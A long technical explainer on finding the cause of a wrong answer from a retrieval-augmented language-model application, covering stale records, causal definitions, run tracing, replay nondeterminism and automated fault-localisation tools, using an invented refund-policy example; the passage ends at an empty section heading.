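# Tracing the cause of a bad answer from an LLM application: retrieval records, model internals and the limits of attribution

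## What it means to find the cause of a bad answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue any text it receives. Before the model answers, other software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Developers use RAG because the facts a model can supply on its own don't update after its training ends and don't include a company's private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to supply this missing information.

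An answer from a RAG application depends on the documents, the search, the instructions, the model and the machines that run it. A fault in any of them can produce the same wrong answer. Tang and colleagues point out that when software rewrites a question before the search, a bad rewrite leads only to a weaker answer, with nothing to show where the loss occurred. Anyone tracing a wrong answer needs to know how the parts fit together and to decide what would count as finding the cause.

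### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the application converts web pages, PDFs and tables into plain text and cuts the text into passages small enough to store and retrieve one by one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a small overlap between neighbouring passages, so that less context is lost, and advises developers to keep headings, timestamps and authorship as metadata. Cutting text at a fixed length can still separate a rule from its exception, and each is then stored as if it were complete.

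A second, smaller model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The passage, its embedding and its metadata make up one record, and the records sit in a vector database, a store that can find the embeddings nearest to a given one. When a question arrives, the application embeds it with the same embedding model and, as Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, describe, fetches the K most similar passages, the top-K. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *s* with embeddings *E(q)* and *E(s)*,

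$$\text{sim}(q,s)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(s)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(s)\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or date. A withdrawn policy and its replacement cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so they can score almost equally well.

The application then combines the instructions, the question, the fetched passages and any earlier turns of the conversation into the context, which the model uses to generate its answer. The model also draws on parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training without a passage, and nothing in the basic design forces it to favor the passages when the two conflict.

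### Inside the model

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training has set and stay the same from one question to the next. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. If the model is about to complete "you can return it within", an attention head can carry information from "60 days" in a fetched passage to the end of that phrase.

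The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, they change with every input, so they form a record of one computation. After the last layer, the model has a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores to probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the pick often involves a random draw, the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

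### An invented case

In this invented example, a shop runs a support assistant on a RAG application. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat for a refund, and the assistant answers 60 days. The current policy allows 30, but the old policy page, with the 60-day limit, is still in the database.

The old page is the obvious suspect, but an investigator would have at least six candidates:

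- The context included the stale record, and the model took the figure from it.
- The current page ranked too low to reach the top-K, so the model never received it.
- Both pages reached the model, and ambiguous instructions ("answer from our policy documents") left open which of them to follow.
- The old policy stood on the public website for years, and the model absorbed the 60-day figure in training.
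- The model's provider had switched to a new version, which handles conflicting passages differently from the old one.
- The serving software, which runs the model, cut off part of the context or corrupted the computation, although the documents and weights were in order.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates wrong answers that follow a failed search from wrong answers that the model gives with the right passage in its context. The two kinds need different repairs. Better indexing might fix the first kind, but it would do little for the second, where the problem is in the prompt or in how the model uses the context.

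There is good evidence that a stale record can make a model answer wrongly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official answer had changed. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly unaided, then supplied one outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of Llama's answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong (both are families of openly available models). An explicit instruction to follow it raised the figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more accurate model, also changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right on its own when given one outdated document.

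Those rates give the shop good reason to suspect the old page, but they do not prove that it caused this wrong answer. They support the general claim that outdated documents cause wrong answers, while the shop needs a claim about one answer on one day. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars. General causal models are useful for prediction, but explaining a particular crash requires what philosophers call actual causation.

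### Three meanings of "cause"

Someone who blames the old page may mean that the failure would not have happened without it. This is the but-for test, the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. An investigator applies it by removing the page from the context and running the request again, which is called replay.

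The claim may instead be that the old page is sufficient by itself, meaning that the model still answers 60 days when the old page is the only passage it receives. Any such test holds the question, the instructions and the model fixed, so it will not reveal whether the instructions contributed to the failure.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) defines necessary and sufficient explanations as sets of factors. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set that reproduces the outcome when all other factors are removed. In the paper's example, a simulated car crashes on a track with numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3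 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone would not have caused it. According to the paper, an engineer needs a necessary set to avoid the failure and a sufficient set to reproduce it for testing, and can't infer either set from the other.

Both definitions work most cleanly when the same input always gives the same output. With a random draw in the process, it is often more sensible to say that the old page raised the probability of the failure. In symbols, with *C* for the presence of the page and *E* for the wrong answer,

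$$P(E \mid C) > P(E \mid \text{not } C).$$

This inequality can mislead when its probabilities are estimated from logs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the standard example of a falling barometer, which makes a storm more likely without causing it, because low air pressure causes both. In the shop, an old page about delivery charges might turn up in the context whenever the old refund page does. The logs would then link the delivery page to wrong refund answers, even though deleting it would change nothing. David Lewis, whose account is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), avoided this problem by comparing the actual chance of the event with the chance it would have had without the supposed cause. For an investigator, that means deliberately changing the context instead of counting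 what occurred together in the logs.

The three meanings of "cause" can lead to different conclusions even about a single page. Suppose the investigator runs the customer's question 100 times with the old page in the context and 100 times without it. With the page, the model answers "60 days" in 90 runs. Without it, the model still gives that answer in 60 runs, perhaps because it learned the old figure in training. The page therefore raises the probability of failure.

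Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor, given that both did occur. In this example, 90 runs in 100 fail with the page and 60 fail without it. At least 30 of the 90 failures must depend on the page, since that is the net increase, and at most 40 can, since only 40 runs succeed without it. The probability of necessity is therefore between 33% and 44%, so any one of these failures would more likely than not have happened anyway. Their probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the page would cause a failure in a run that succeeded without it. Adding the page would cause between 30 and 40 of the 40 successful runs to fail, so this probability is between 75% and 100%.

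So the page strongly tends to produce wrong answers, but it is probably not the but-for cause of this one. More runs would make the 90 and the 60 more precise, but they would not reduce the ranges to single values, because no single run happens both with and without the page. The ranges shrink to their lower ends, 33% and 75%, only if the investigator can assume that the old page never turns a wrong answer into a right one. That assumption seems fair for a withdrawn refund policy.

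### When two causes would each have been enough

Now suppose the context also contains an old FAQ entry with the 60-day limit. The model answers 60 days if either text is present and 30 days if both are removed. Removing only the policy page and replaying the request doesn't change the answer, and neither does removing only the FAQ entry. By the but-for test, applied to one text at a time, neither text caused the failure.

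This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes would each have produced the failure alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such factors as individually sufficient and only jointly necessary. Ordinary joint causes are each necessary but not sufficient alone. If the old page misleads the model only when combined with an instruction to prefer the longest passage, removing either one fixes the answer, so each passes the but-for test.

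There is less agreement about whether each overdetermining cause counts as a cause. Anglo-American courts hold two culpable people liable when either one's act alone would have done the harm. Elimelech and colleagues describe two arsonists whose matches would each have burned down the forest alone, and they count each match as an actual cause though neither is a but-for cause. Lewis thought such cases were too unclear to test a theory with. The shop doesn't need to settle the dispute, because it has to remove both texts either way.

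In pre-emption, one cause produces the outcome, but a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. For example, the model may have taken 60 days from the old page, but its parametric knowledge would have supplied the same figure had the page been missing. Removing the page leaves the answer unchanged, as it also does in overdetermination, where the page and parametric knowledge both contribute. Inputs and outputs alone may not distinguish the two cases, which is one reason to look inside the model.

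### The immediate cause and the cause further back

Even when the old page is clearly at fault, we still need to explain why it was there. The page in the context is the immediate cause of the bad answer. An earlier cause is the ingestion job, the program that loads documents into the database, which added the new policy but never deleted the old one. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a search system that indexes a document store's version history along with its published pages can return superseded versions alongside current ones.

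The same distinction applies inside the model. The immediate source of the 60-day figure may be a group of attention heads, and the original source a training document. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, write the probability of an output as $P(y \mid x, E, M, T, \theta)$, where *y* is the output, *x* the user's input, *E* external material such as fetched passages, *M* the model, *T* its training data and *θ* its weights. An investigator can trace the output through the external material to the database, or through the weights to the training data. The formula has no term for the serving software, so it doesn't cover serving faults.

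Experiments also show less about more distant causes. Once the old page is in the context, the model's output does not depend on whether a faulty job or a careless employee left it in the database. Philosophers say that the nearer cause "screens off" the more distant one. Replaying the model's final step therefore cannot identify the ingestion job, and the evidence has to come from timestamps, job logs and earlier versions of the database. A cause can also be distant within a single run if the application searches several times before it answers. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) note in *When Failures Propagate* that an error in the first search may surface only as a wrong answer at the third step.

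### What the investigator can examine

An investigator with access only to the database can find the old page in the records, check whether the current one is also there, and see from the metadata when each was added. If the question's embedding was saved, or the embedding model is still available, the investigator can also recompute the ranking. This evidence can show that the old page could have misled the model, but not that the model used it.

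An investigator who can only query the model can still change the context and observe the answers, for example by supplying the original passages without the old page, the old page alone, or no passages at all. This is enough to test each of the three meanings for anything in the context, provided the provider still serves the version that failed. Ten passages have 1,024 possible combinations, and each needs repeated runs if the output is random, so practical methods test only some of them. The investigator cannot see the database without separate access to it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, consider a company that runs its application on somebody else's closed model. Their investigator has the database, the customer's question and the wrong answer, and can rerun the application, but cannot see inside the retriever or the model.

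An investigator who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and read and alter its activations. Ahmed and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B to learn how a date in the prompt affected the model's choice between an old and a current answer. At the first layer where the effect was clear, the attention heads accounted for a shift of 0.91 logits and the feed-forward block for −0.17. No outsider could make that measurement on a closed model. To trace the 60-day figure back to a page in the training data, the investigator also needs that data, because the weights do not include it.

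## Recording and replaying the failed run

Most of the evidence an investigator would want exists only if the application stored it when the customer asked her question. A run trace records every step of one run, including each step's inputs, outputs and versions. With a good trace, the shop can rule out some of its six candidates by reading the trace and test others by sending the recorded request to the model again.

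### What a run trace must hold

Ordinary monitoring tends to miss this kind of failure. When a model answers from a stale page, no component crashes, and response times and memory use look normal. *LLMRCA* (Tan, He and colleagues) cites a manual check of 100 LLM applications that found 552 faults, 46.9% of which affected answer quality. To trace such faults, developers have to store the text that passed through the application as well as performance measurements.

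| Item in the trace | What it helps to rule out | If nobody stored it |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompt, exactly as sent | A missing passage, a badly filled template, text that the application cut off | Lost, unless every part and the code that joined them survive |
| Search query and its embedding | A bad rewrite of the customer's question | A rewrite by a model is lost; the same embedding model can recompute the embedding |
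| Identifiers, scores and text of the returned records | A current page that ranked too low; a later edit to a record | Recoverable only from an old state of the database |
| Versions of the index and the embedding model | A change to the search since the failure | Deployment logs may still have them |
| Search filters, such as language or date | A filter that excluded the right page | Recoverable if the code fixes them, otherwise often lost |
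| Version of the model and of the serving software | An update that changed the answers | Often lost if another company runs the model |
| Sampling settings: temperature, seed, maximum length | An unusually random draw or an answer cut short | A seed that the software chose at random is lost |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | Wrong data from another system, such as an order database | Usually lost, because live data changes |

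If the stored prompt for the coat question contains the current refund page and no other text about refunds, the investigator can rule out the stale record and the current page's low ranking, and turn to the model's training, its version and the serving software. If the prompt also contains the stale record, that record and the ambiguous instructions both remain possible causes.

The serving software may truncate the prompt after the application sends it, so the trace should also include the input token count that the server reported. If that count is well below the investigator's own count for the stored prompt, part of the prompt probably never reached the model.

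Some data is worth storing mainly because it can't be recreated later. A rewritten query may have been randomly sampled, and the provider may have withdrawn the model that produced the answer. Search results may be recoverable, but only by rebuilding the index as it was on the day of the run.

Standard tools record only part of what happens in a run. Tan and colleagues built a question-answering application from LlamaIndex, a toolkit for RAG applications, and vLLM, a program that serves models. LlamaIndex recorded the whole context as one block, without separating the passages from the prompt template, and vLLM recorded only the request as a whole. The researchers added their own recording points, which slightly increased the average response time over 1,000 requests, from 2.1 to 2.19 seconds. Their list of key attributes still includes only part of each embedding and no index version.

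A full trace also contains personal data. The customer's question may include her name and order number, and the passages may come from other people's files. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it, but an investigator may want a trace months later. Masking names before storage reduces the privacy risk, but the model may answer the masked prompt differently. One compromise is to keep full traces for a few weeks and after that only those linked to a complaint. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has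 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require storing every prompt in full, so a lawful log could lack the detail needed to replay a run.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

An investigator can replay a run in two ways. Rerunning the whole application also tests the search, but it uses today's database, so any change since the failure gets mixed into the result. Sending the stored final prompt straight to the model avoids that problem. Even then the answer may differ from the original. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a served model's output as

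$$y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *s* the seed of the random draw, *M* the model's code and weights, and *D* the deployment, meaning the serving software and the chips it runs on. *T* stands for settings that fix which computing routines the software uses. *B* is the state of the batch, which includes the other requests that the server is processing at the same moment. A trace can hold the prompt and seed and identify the model and deployment. The customer of a closed model has no way to see the batch.

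The random draw is the easiest difference to control. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the top one. At higher temperatures, a fixed seed makes the draw repeatable. However, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed doesn't remove numerical differences in how the scores are computed.

Those differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. The company argues that answers vary when a server runs a language model because the server groups requests into batches for speed.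 The order of additions depends on the batch size, which changes with the number of other users. A common explanation had been that the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, but the company argues that this isn't the cause, since the same batch of requests gives the same result every time.

To measure the effect, the company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

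Both birthplaces are correct, so that test mostly shows how small a difference can change the text. Xin and colleagues report a result closer to the investigator's problem: changing only the load on a server running SGLang, another serving program, changed the answer to 33 of 1,319 school-level math problems (2.5%). A refund answer that was wrong at a busy hour might therefore be right when the investigator replays the run on a quiet server.

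Caching, like other users' requests, can cause variation. Servers often save the computation for recurring text, such as the instructions at the start of every prompt, and reuse it for later requests, which changes how many tokens the model processes in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending every request alone, so that no batch can vary. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed, which is a good reason to record that software's version.

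Anyone who runs the model themselves can make its output exactly repeatable, but it will run more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with its improved batch-invariant version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on this work, and vLLM has one too. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing determinism could force its whole batch through the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. It suggests that such slowdowns may be why people use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

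Newer designs slow generation less. *CoRun* (2026) pads requests to repeatable shapes so that the server can keep using most of its faster routines. Xin and colleagues report that their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM.

If the original run used ordinary serving, a deterministic replay will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the one the customer received. For an investigator, this limitation matters more than speed.

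Updates by the model's provider are harder to deal with. The provider can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the serving software without changing the model's name. If the provider offers dated versions, the application should request one and record which it used. Otherwise, the shop can send the same test questions every day and look for a sudden shift in the answers. This would reveal many updates, but it wouldn't restore the old version.

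### Treating the failure as a rate

The same request can succeed on one run and fail on another, so a single replay proves little. Estimating the failure rate, the share of replays that give the wrong answer, is more useful.

Suppose the assistant gives the 60-day answer in 5% of runs. The chance that *n* independent replays all come out right is $0.95^n$, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

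$$1 - 0.95^{n}.$$

This first exceeds 95% at *n* = 59. An investigator who stops after 20 replays would see no failure 36% of the time and might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. If a wrong answer appeared in only 8 runs out of 1,000, as "New York City" did in the Feynman test, the investigator would need 373 replays to reach 95%.

By the same arithmetic, 59 replays without a failure let the investigator claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero.

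Comparing rates before and after a fix takes more data than people tend to expect. Say the stored request fails in 3 of 20 replays, an engineer rewrites the instructions, and the new version fails in 0 of 20. If the rewrite made no difference, the 3 failures could have fallen anywhere among the 40 runs. The chance that all of them fell in the first group is

$$\frac{20}{40}\times\frac{19}{39}\times\frac{18}{38}\approx 0.12.$$

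This is the one-sided *p*-value of Fisher's exact test. A useless fix would produce a result this favorable about one time in eight, well above the usual 5% threshold, so the test doesn't establish whether the fix worked. With twice as many runs and the same proportions, 6 failures in 40 against 0 in 40, the *p*-value falls to about 0.013.

These calculations assume that the replays are independent. At temperature 0 on an otherwise idle server, 59 replays may all return the same answer and so count as only one. The investigator should use the original temperature with different seeds and spread the replays over busy and quiet hours. Alternating the old and new versions also helps, because a provider's update partway through would then affect both.

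### Locating a faulty component automatically

A busy application produces far more traces than anyone can read, so researchers have tried to automate the first step of finding a fault. Tan and colleagues designed LLMRCA to rank the likely sources of a fault using machine measurements, log messages and traces. For each request, it builds a graph that links the application's components to their measurements, log messages and the text they handled. A neural network learns from 1,000 normal requests to reproduce such graphs. When a request goes wrong, LLMRCA flags the parts of its graph that the network reproduces unusually badly, then keeps only those connected to the request by an unbroken chain of abnormal parts.

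LLMRCA uses three scores to diagnose bad answers. The first is the similarity between the question and the fetched passages, and a low value indicates a search problem. The second is the similarity between the passages and the answer, and a low value indicates that the model used the passages poorly. For the third, a language model judges whether the prompt is reasonable.

The researchers tested LLMRCA on their own RAG application, which ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, by injecting 42 faults of ten types. With 100 different questions, LLMRCA ranked the right component first for 65.9% of requests with performance faults, such as a shortage of processor time, compared with 33.3% for the best of eight older methods. For faults in answer quality, it ranked the right cause first 91.2% of the time, or 92.9% when every request was the same question. There was no other method to compare it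 with on these faults.

The quality figures come from only 14 faults, and they are high partly because those faults were so large. To simulate an outdated database, the researchers replaced its entire contents with another dataset. To simulate a model fault, they swapped Llama for Qwen, a change anyone could have found by comparing the model names in two traces. None of the ten fault types involved a single wrong passage among good ones.

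In the shop's case, the old refund page is very similar to the question and the 60-day answer is very similar to the page, so both similarity scores would probably be high. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot assess factual accuracy.

In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on the servers alone. They compared 24 methods, including random choice, on a deployment with four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. They overloaded the processor, used up memory, delayed network traffic or halved the GPU's power limit, repeating each fault 30 times. Every method received the fault's start time and data from before and during the fault, then ranked six components as possible causes. Random choice would rank the right one first about 17% of the time.

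| Method | Data it used | Processor | Memory | Network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | Measurements | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | Measurements | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| MM-BARO | Measurements, logs, traces | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
| PDiagnose | Measurements, logs, traces | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TraceRCA | Traces | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of injected faults for which the method ranked the faulty component first, from Scheinert and colleagues.*

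In the paper's results, NSigma, which uses only measurements, had higher first-place accuracy than both methods that combine several kinds of data, except on memory faults, where one of the two, MM-BARO, did slightly better. These first-place results don't support the abstract's claim that combined methods are the most accurate.

No method handled the GPU fault well. The best scored 37%, while always naming the same one of the three affected workers would have scored 33%. Lowering the power limit slowed the model, but the GPU measurements given to the methods, such as utilization, stayed the same.

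The researchers examined six methods more closely and found that five regularly identified the gateway, the component that passes requests to the workers, as the cause. Delays become visible there even when they start further down. An engineer who trusted such a ranking would start by inspecting a healthy component.

Scheinert and colleagues treated the model as interchangeable and never checked whether its answers were correct. Their results therefore cover slow or failing servers, not wrong answers from healthy ones. Serving faults can corrupt text as well as delay it. The paper cites an analysis of 929 bugs in serving software, in which more than 35% caused symptoms such as wrong output or a hang rather than a crash.

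At best, these methods identify which component the shop should inspect. If LLMRCA ranks the search step first, someone still has to find out whether the index, a filter or the documents were at fault. LLMRCA may also detect no anomaly if the old refund page has been in the database for months, because the normal requests used for training will include some that fetched it.

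## Finding the step at which the run went wrong

In an application that searches once and then answers, the fault arose either before or after the model received its passages. An investigator who can replay the stored prompt can usually tell which by rerunning the question with different passages.

### Substitution tests

A substitution test runs the same question and instructions under three conditions: with no passages, with the recorded passages, and with passages that a person has confirmed to contain the right answer. Each "right" or "wrong" below is the usual result over many replays.

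| No passages | Recorded passages | Correct passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The recorded passages lacked the answer or contained a wrong one: inspect the search and the documents |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The recorded passages led the model away from an answer it could give unaided |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model or the instructions fail even with good material, or the "correct" passages don't really answer the question |
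| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Adding any passages spoils the answer, perhaps because of the prompt template or the length of the context |
| Either | Right | Right | The failure doesn't recur: it was a rare random result, or something has changed since |
| Either | Right | Wrong | The supposedly correct passages are worse than the recorded ones: check them and the expected answer |

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 60 days both with no passages and with the recorded ones, but 30 days with the current policy page. This matches the first row, so the shop should look at its search and its database. The answer without passages suggests that the model also learned the old figure in training, so deleting the stale page won't fix the answer unless the current page reaches the model.

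The test without passages can easily fail to show what the model remembers. If the instructions tell the model to answer only from the documents, it may decline because it is following that instruction. Removing the instruction would let it answer, but then the investigator has changed both the passages and the instructions.

Replacing the old refund page with the current one both adds the right figure and removes the wrong one, so it's better to also run a version that adds the current page and leaves the old one in place. If the model then answers 30 days, the missing page was enough to explain the failure. If it still answers 60, the old page can cause the wrong answer even when the current page is present.

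Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) built this kind of test into *RAGExplorer*, a tool for comparing versions of a RAG application. A developer can remove a passage, or swap in the matching passage from another version, and have the model answer again. Because two versions may split the same document differently, the tool matches passages by the words they share. It divides the number of distinct words that appear in both passages by the number that appear in either, and by default keeps pairs that score above 0.3.

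If removing a passage changes the answer from wrong to right, the paper treats that as direct evidence that the passage caused the failure. But one correct answer after the removal is weak evidence, because the same request may sometimes succeed with nothing removed.

### A fixed order of checks

Substitution tests take several runs per failure, so a developer with hundreds of failures will want something cheaper. RAGExplorer sorts failures by a fixed series of checks on the stored run. Its labels come from a catalogue of seven failure points that Barnett and colleagues published in 2024. The checks assume a search in two stages, in which a first search produces a long list of candidates and a second model, the reranker, may reorder them before the best few go into the context. Once an answer has been found wrong, the checks run in this order and stop at the first match:

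1. If the documents can't answer the question and the application answered anyway, the label is Missing Content.
2. If the output breaks the required format, the label is Wrong Format.
3. If the candidate list contains less than 70% of the sentences needed for the answer, the label is Missed the Top Ranked Documents.
4. If the candidate list contains enough of them but the final context has less than 70%, the label is Not in Context.
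5. If the context contains every needed sentence, the label is Not Extracted, meaning that the model had the answer and didn't use it.
6. For the remaining cases, a language model chooses between Incorrect Specificity ("France" where the question asks for "Paris"), Incomplete and Unknown.

Tian and colleagues chose 70% because applications often answered correctly with only part of the evidence. The checks also need a list of the sentences that support the right answer, which comes with their test set of 2,556 questions about news articles but not with a customer's complaint.

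Each failure gets one label, so when a run has two faults, the label depends on which check comes first. An answer with broken formatting and no relevant evidence is labelled Wrong Format. If a developer fixes only the formatting, the same question will fail again under a different label.

One of the paper's case studies shows this happening across a whole set of questions. An expert who wanted to know whether neighbouring passages should overlap compared an overlap of 200 with no overlap, at a passage size of 500. Accuracy and the usual search measures were almost the same, but the failure labels differed. Without overlap, fewer failures were labelled Missed the Top Ranked Documents and more were labelled Not in Context. The search was finding more of the evidence, but ranking it too low to reach the model. Removing the overlap had fixed one fault but exposed another, so accuracy barely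 changed. The expert's next step was to add a reranker.

A label can also name a stage that didn't cause the failure. In a second case study, an application with an embedding model and a reranker of 8 billion parameters each got 55% of answers right, while one with 0.6-billion-parameter versions of both got 59%. The larger pair had many more Not in Context failures, which seemed to implicate the reranker. After inspecting individual questions, the expert concluded that the larger embedding model was fetching too many similar but irrelevant passages, which led the reranker to make errors. Using smaller passages, a mid-sized embedding model and the small reranker raised accuracy to 60%.

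None of the seven labels covers a false or outdated record, so the coat question fits them badly. If the old and current refund pages both reached the model, the context contains all the evidence for the right answer, and the label would be Not Extracted. A developer might then work on the prompt for a week when the quickest repair is to delete the old page.

### Checking backwards from the answer

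In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe 16 types of error in four stages: cutting the documents into passages, retrieval, reranking and generation. Their classifier, RAGEC, works backwards from the end.

RAGEC first checks whether more than half of the needed passages reached the model. If so, it assigns the error to generation. If not, it checks whether the reranker dropped a needed passage that the search had found. If the reranker didn't, the fault must lie in retrieval or in how the application split the text. To tell which, a language model lists the concepts in the question and looks for each one in the needed passages. If fewer than 80% of the concepts appear there, RAGEC assigns the error to the splitting, and otherwise to retrieval.

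The two procedures can disagree about the same run. For example, a question may need five sentences from five different passages, and the search may find three of those sentences and pass all three to the model. RAGExplorer's rules count this as a search failure because 60% is below their threshold, while RAGEC's rules count it as a model failure because 60% is more than half. Both verdicts are correct under their own rules, which differ in where the designers set the threshold.

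Leung and colleagues compared RAGEC with their own judgments of 377 wrong answers, for which they had named the earliest stage that behaved wrongly.

| Method | Agreement on the stage | Agreement on the error type |
|---|---|---|
| RAGEC, checking backwards | 57.8% | 40.3% |
| Language model checking each stage in forward order | 47.5% | 36.3% |
| Language model given everything in one prompt | 41.1% | 31.1% |

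*Agreement with human labels, from Leung and colleagues.*

The human annotators assigned 161 of the 377 errors to retrieval, so a program that always answered "retrieval" would have agreed with them in 42.7% of cases, slightly more often than the single prompt did. The forward method never correctly identified an error in splitting the documents into passages. It judged that stage without seeing the final answer or what happened to the passages later, and bad splitting is hard to recognize without knowing its effects.

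RAGEC labeled 40 of the 161 retrieval errors as generation errors. Its first check probably explains some of these, because it counts a run as a generation error even when just under half of the evidence is missing.

Even with mistakes of this size, the totals can be useful. After RAGEC sorted 832 wrong answers on one English dataset, the researchers changed how they cut the documents and passed more passages to the model, and wrong answers fell to 534. Errors assigned to cutting dropped from 239 to 88, and those assigned to retrieval from 262 to 130. Generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288, although the model was the same. Perhaps some questions that had failed for lack of evidence now reached the model with enough evidence but failed at generation, as in the overlap case, though the counts alone can't confirm this.

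The same data suggest that fabrication is a small part of the problem. RAGEC classified 34 of the 832 errors as fabricated content and 178 as misinterpretation of passages the model had. However, Leung and colleagues deliberately excluded faults in the documents themselves, so none of their 16 types covers the shop's stale page either.

### Wrong answers with evidence attached

Many commercial RAG products show sources next to an answer, but the answer may not have come from those sources, and many errors may arise even when the search finds something. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, on 1,000 short factual questions, asking each question three times. All three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. They released the full logs, and their company's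 product didn't come first on their main score.

The researchers collected one web document per question and gave every product the same 1,000 documents. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as "canaries", because a product that relies on its documents should decline to answer them. Any answer, even a correct one, lacks support from the documents and most likely comes from the model's parametric knowledge.

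| Product | Canary trials answered, of 54 | Correct among those | Other wrong answers | Wrong answers with retrieved evidence attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53 | 33 | 70 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 | not broken down | not available |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 | 64 | 98% |

*From Do Rosario and colleagues. The last two columns exclude canaries.*

Nearly every wrong answer on the ordinary questions came with retrieved evidence, so empty searches can't explain those errors. But the figures don't show that the evidence caused them. Gemini's records listed passages for almost every request, including those it answered correctly. CustomGPT.ai's product mostly declined to answer when its search returned nothing (258 of its 289 refusals on ordinary questions came without citations), so most of its answers, right or wrong, would have had sources attached. These records also show only that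 the search returned something, not that the passages contained the answer. In earlier pilot runs, the researchers checked the text and found the right answer in the retrieved passages in a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures.

The study's 18 canary questions are too few to separate OpenAI from CustomGPT.ai, whose rates differ by about one question. The gap between those two and Gemini is far too wide to be chance. An explicit instruction to decline when the documents had no answer can't by itself explain that gap, because OpenAI's and Google's products both received one and CustomGPT.ai's did not.

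The study also includes a large-scale substitution test, in which GPT-5.4 answered 28.6% of the questions correctly without documents and 94.8% with OpenAI's document search. The model therefore needed the documents for most of these questions. The canaries are the exception. Gemini got 33 of its 53 canary answers right without any support, so an investigator has to consider that a correct answer may have come from memory even when a source appears beside it.

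### When the application searches several times

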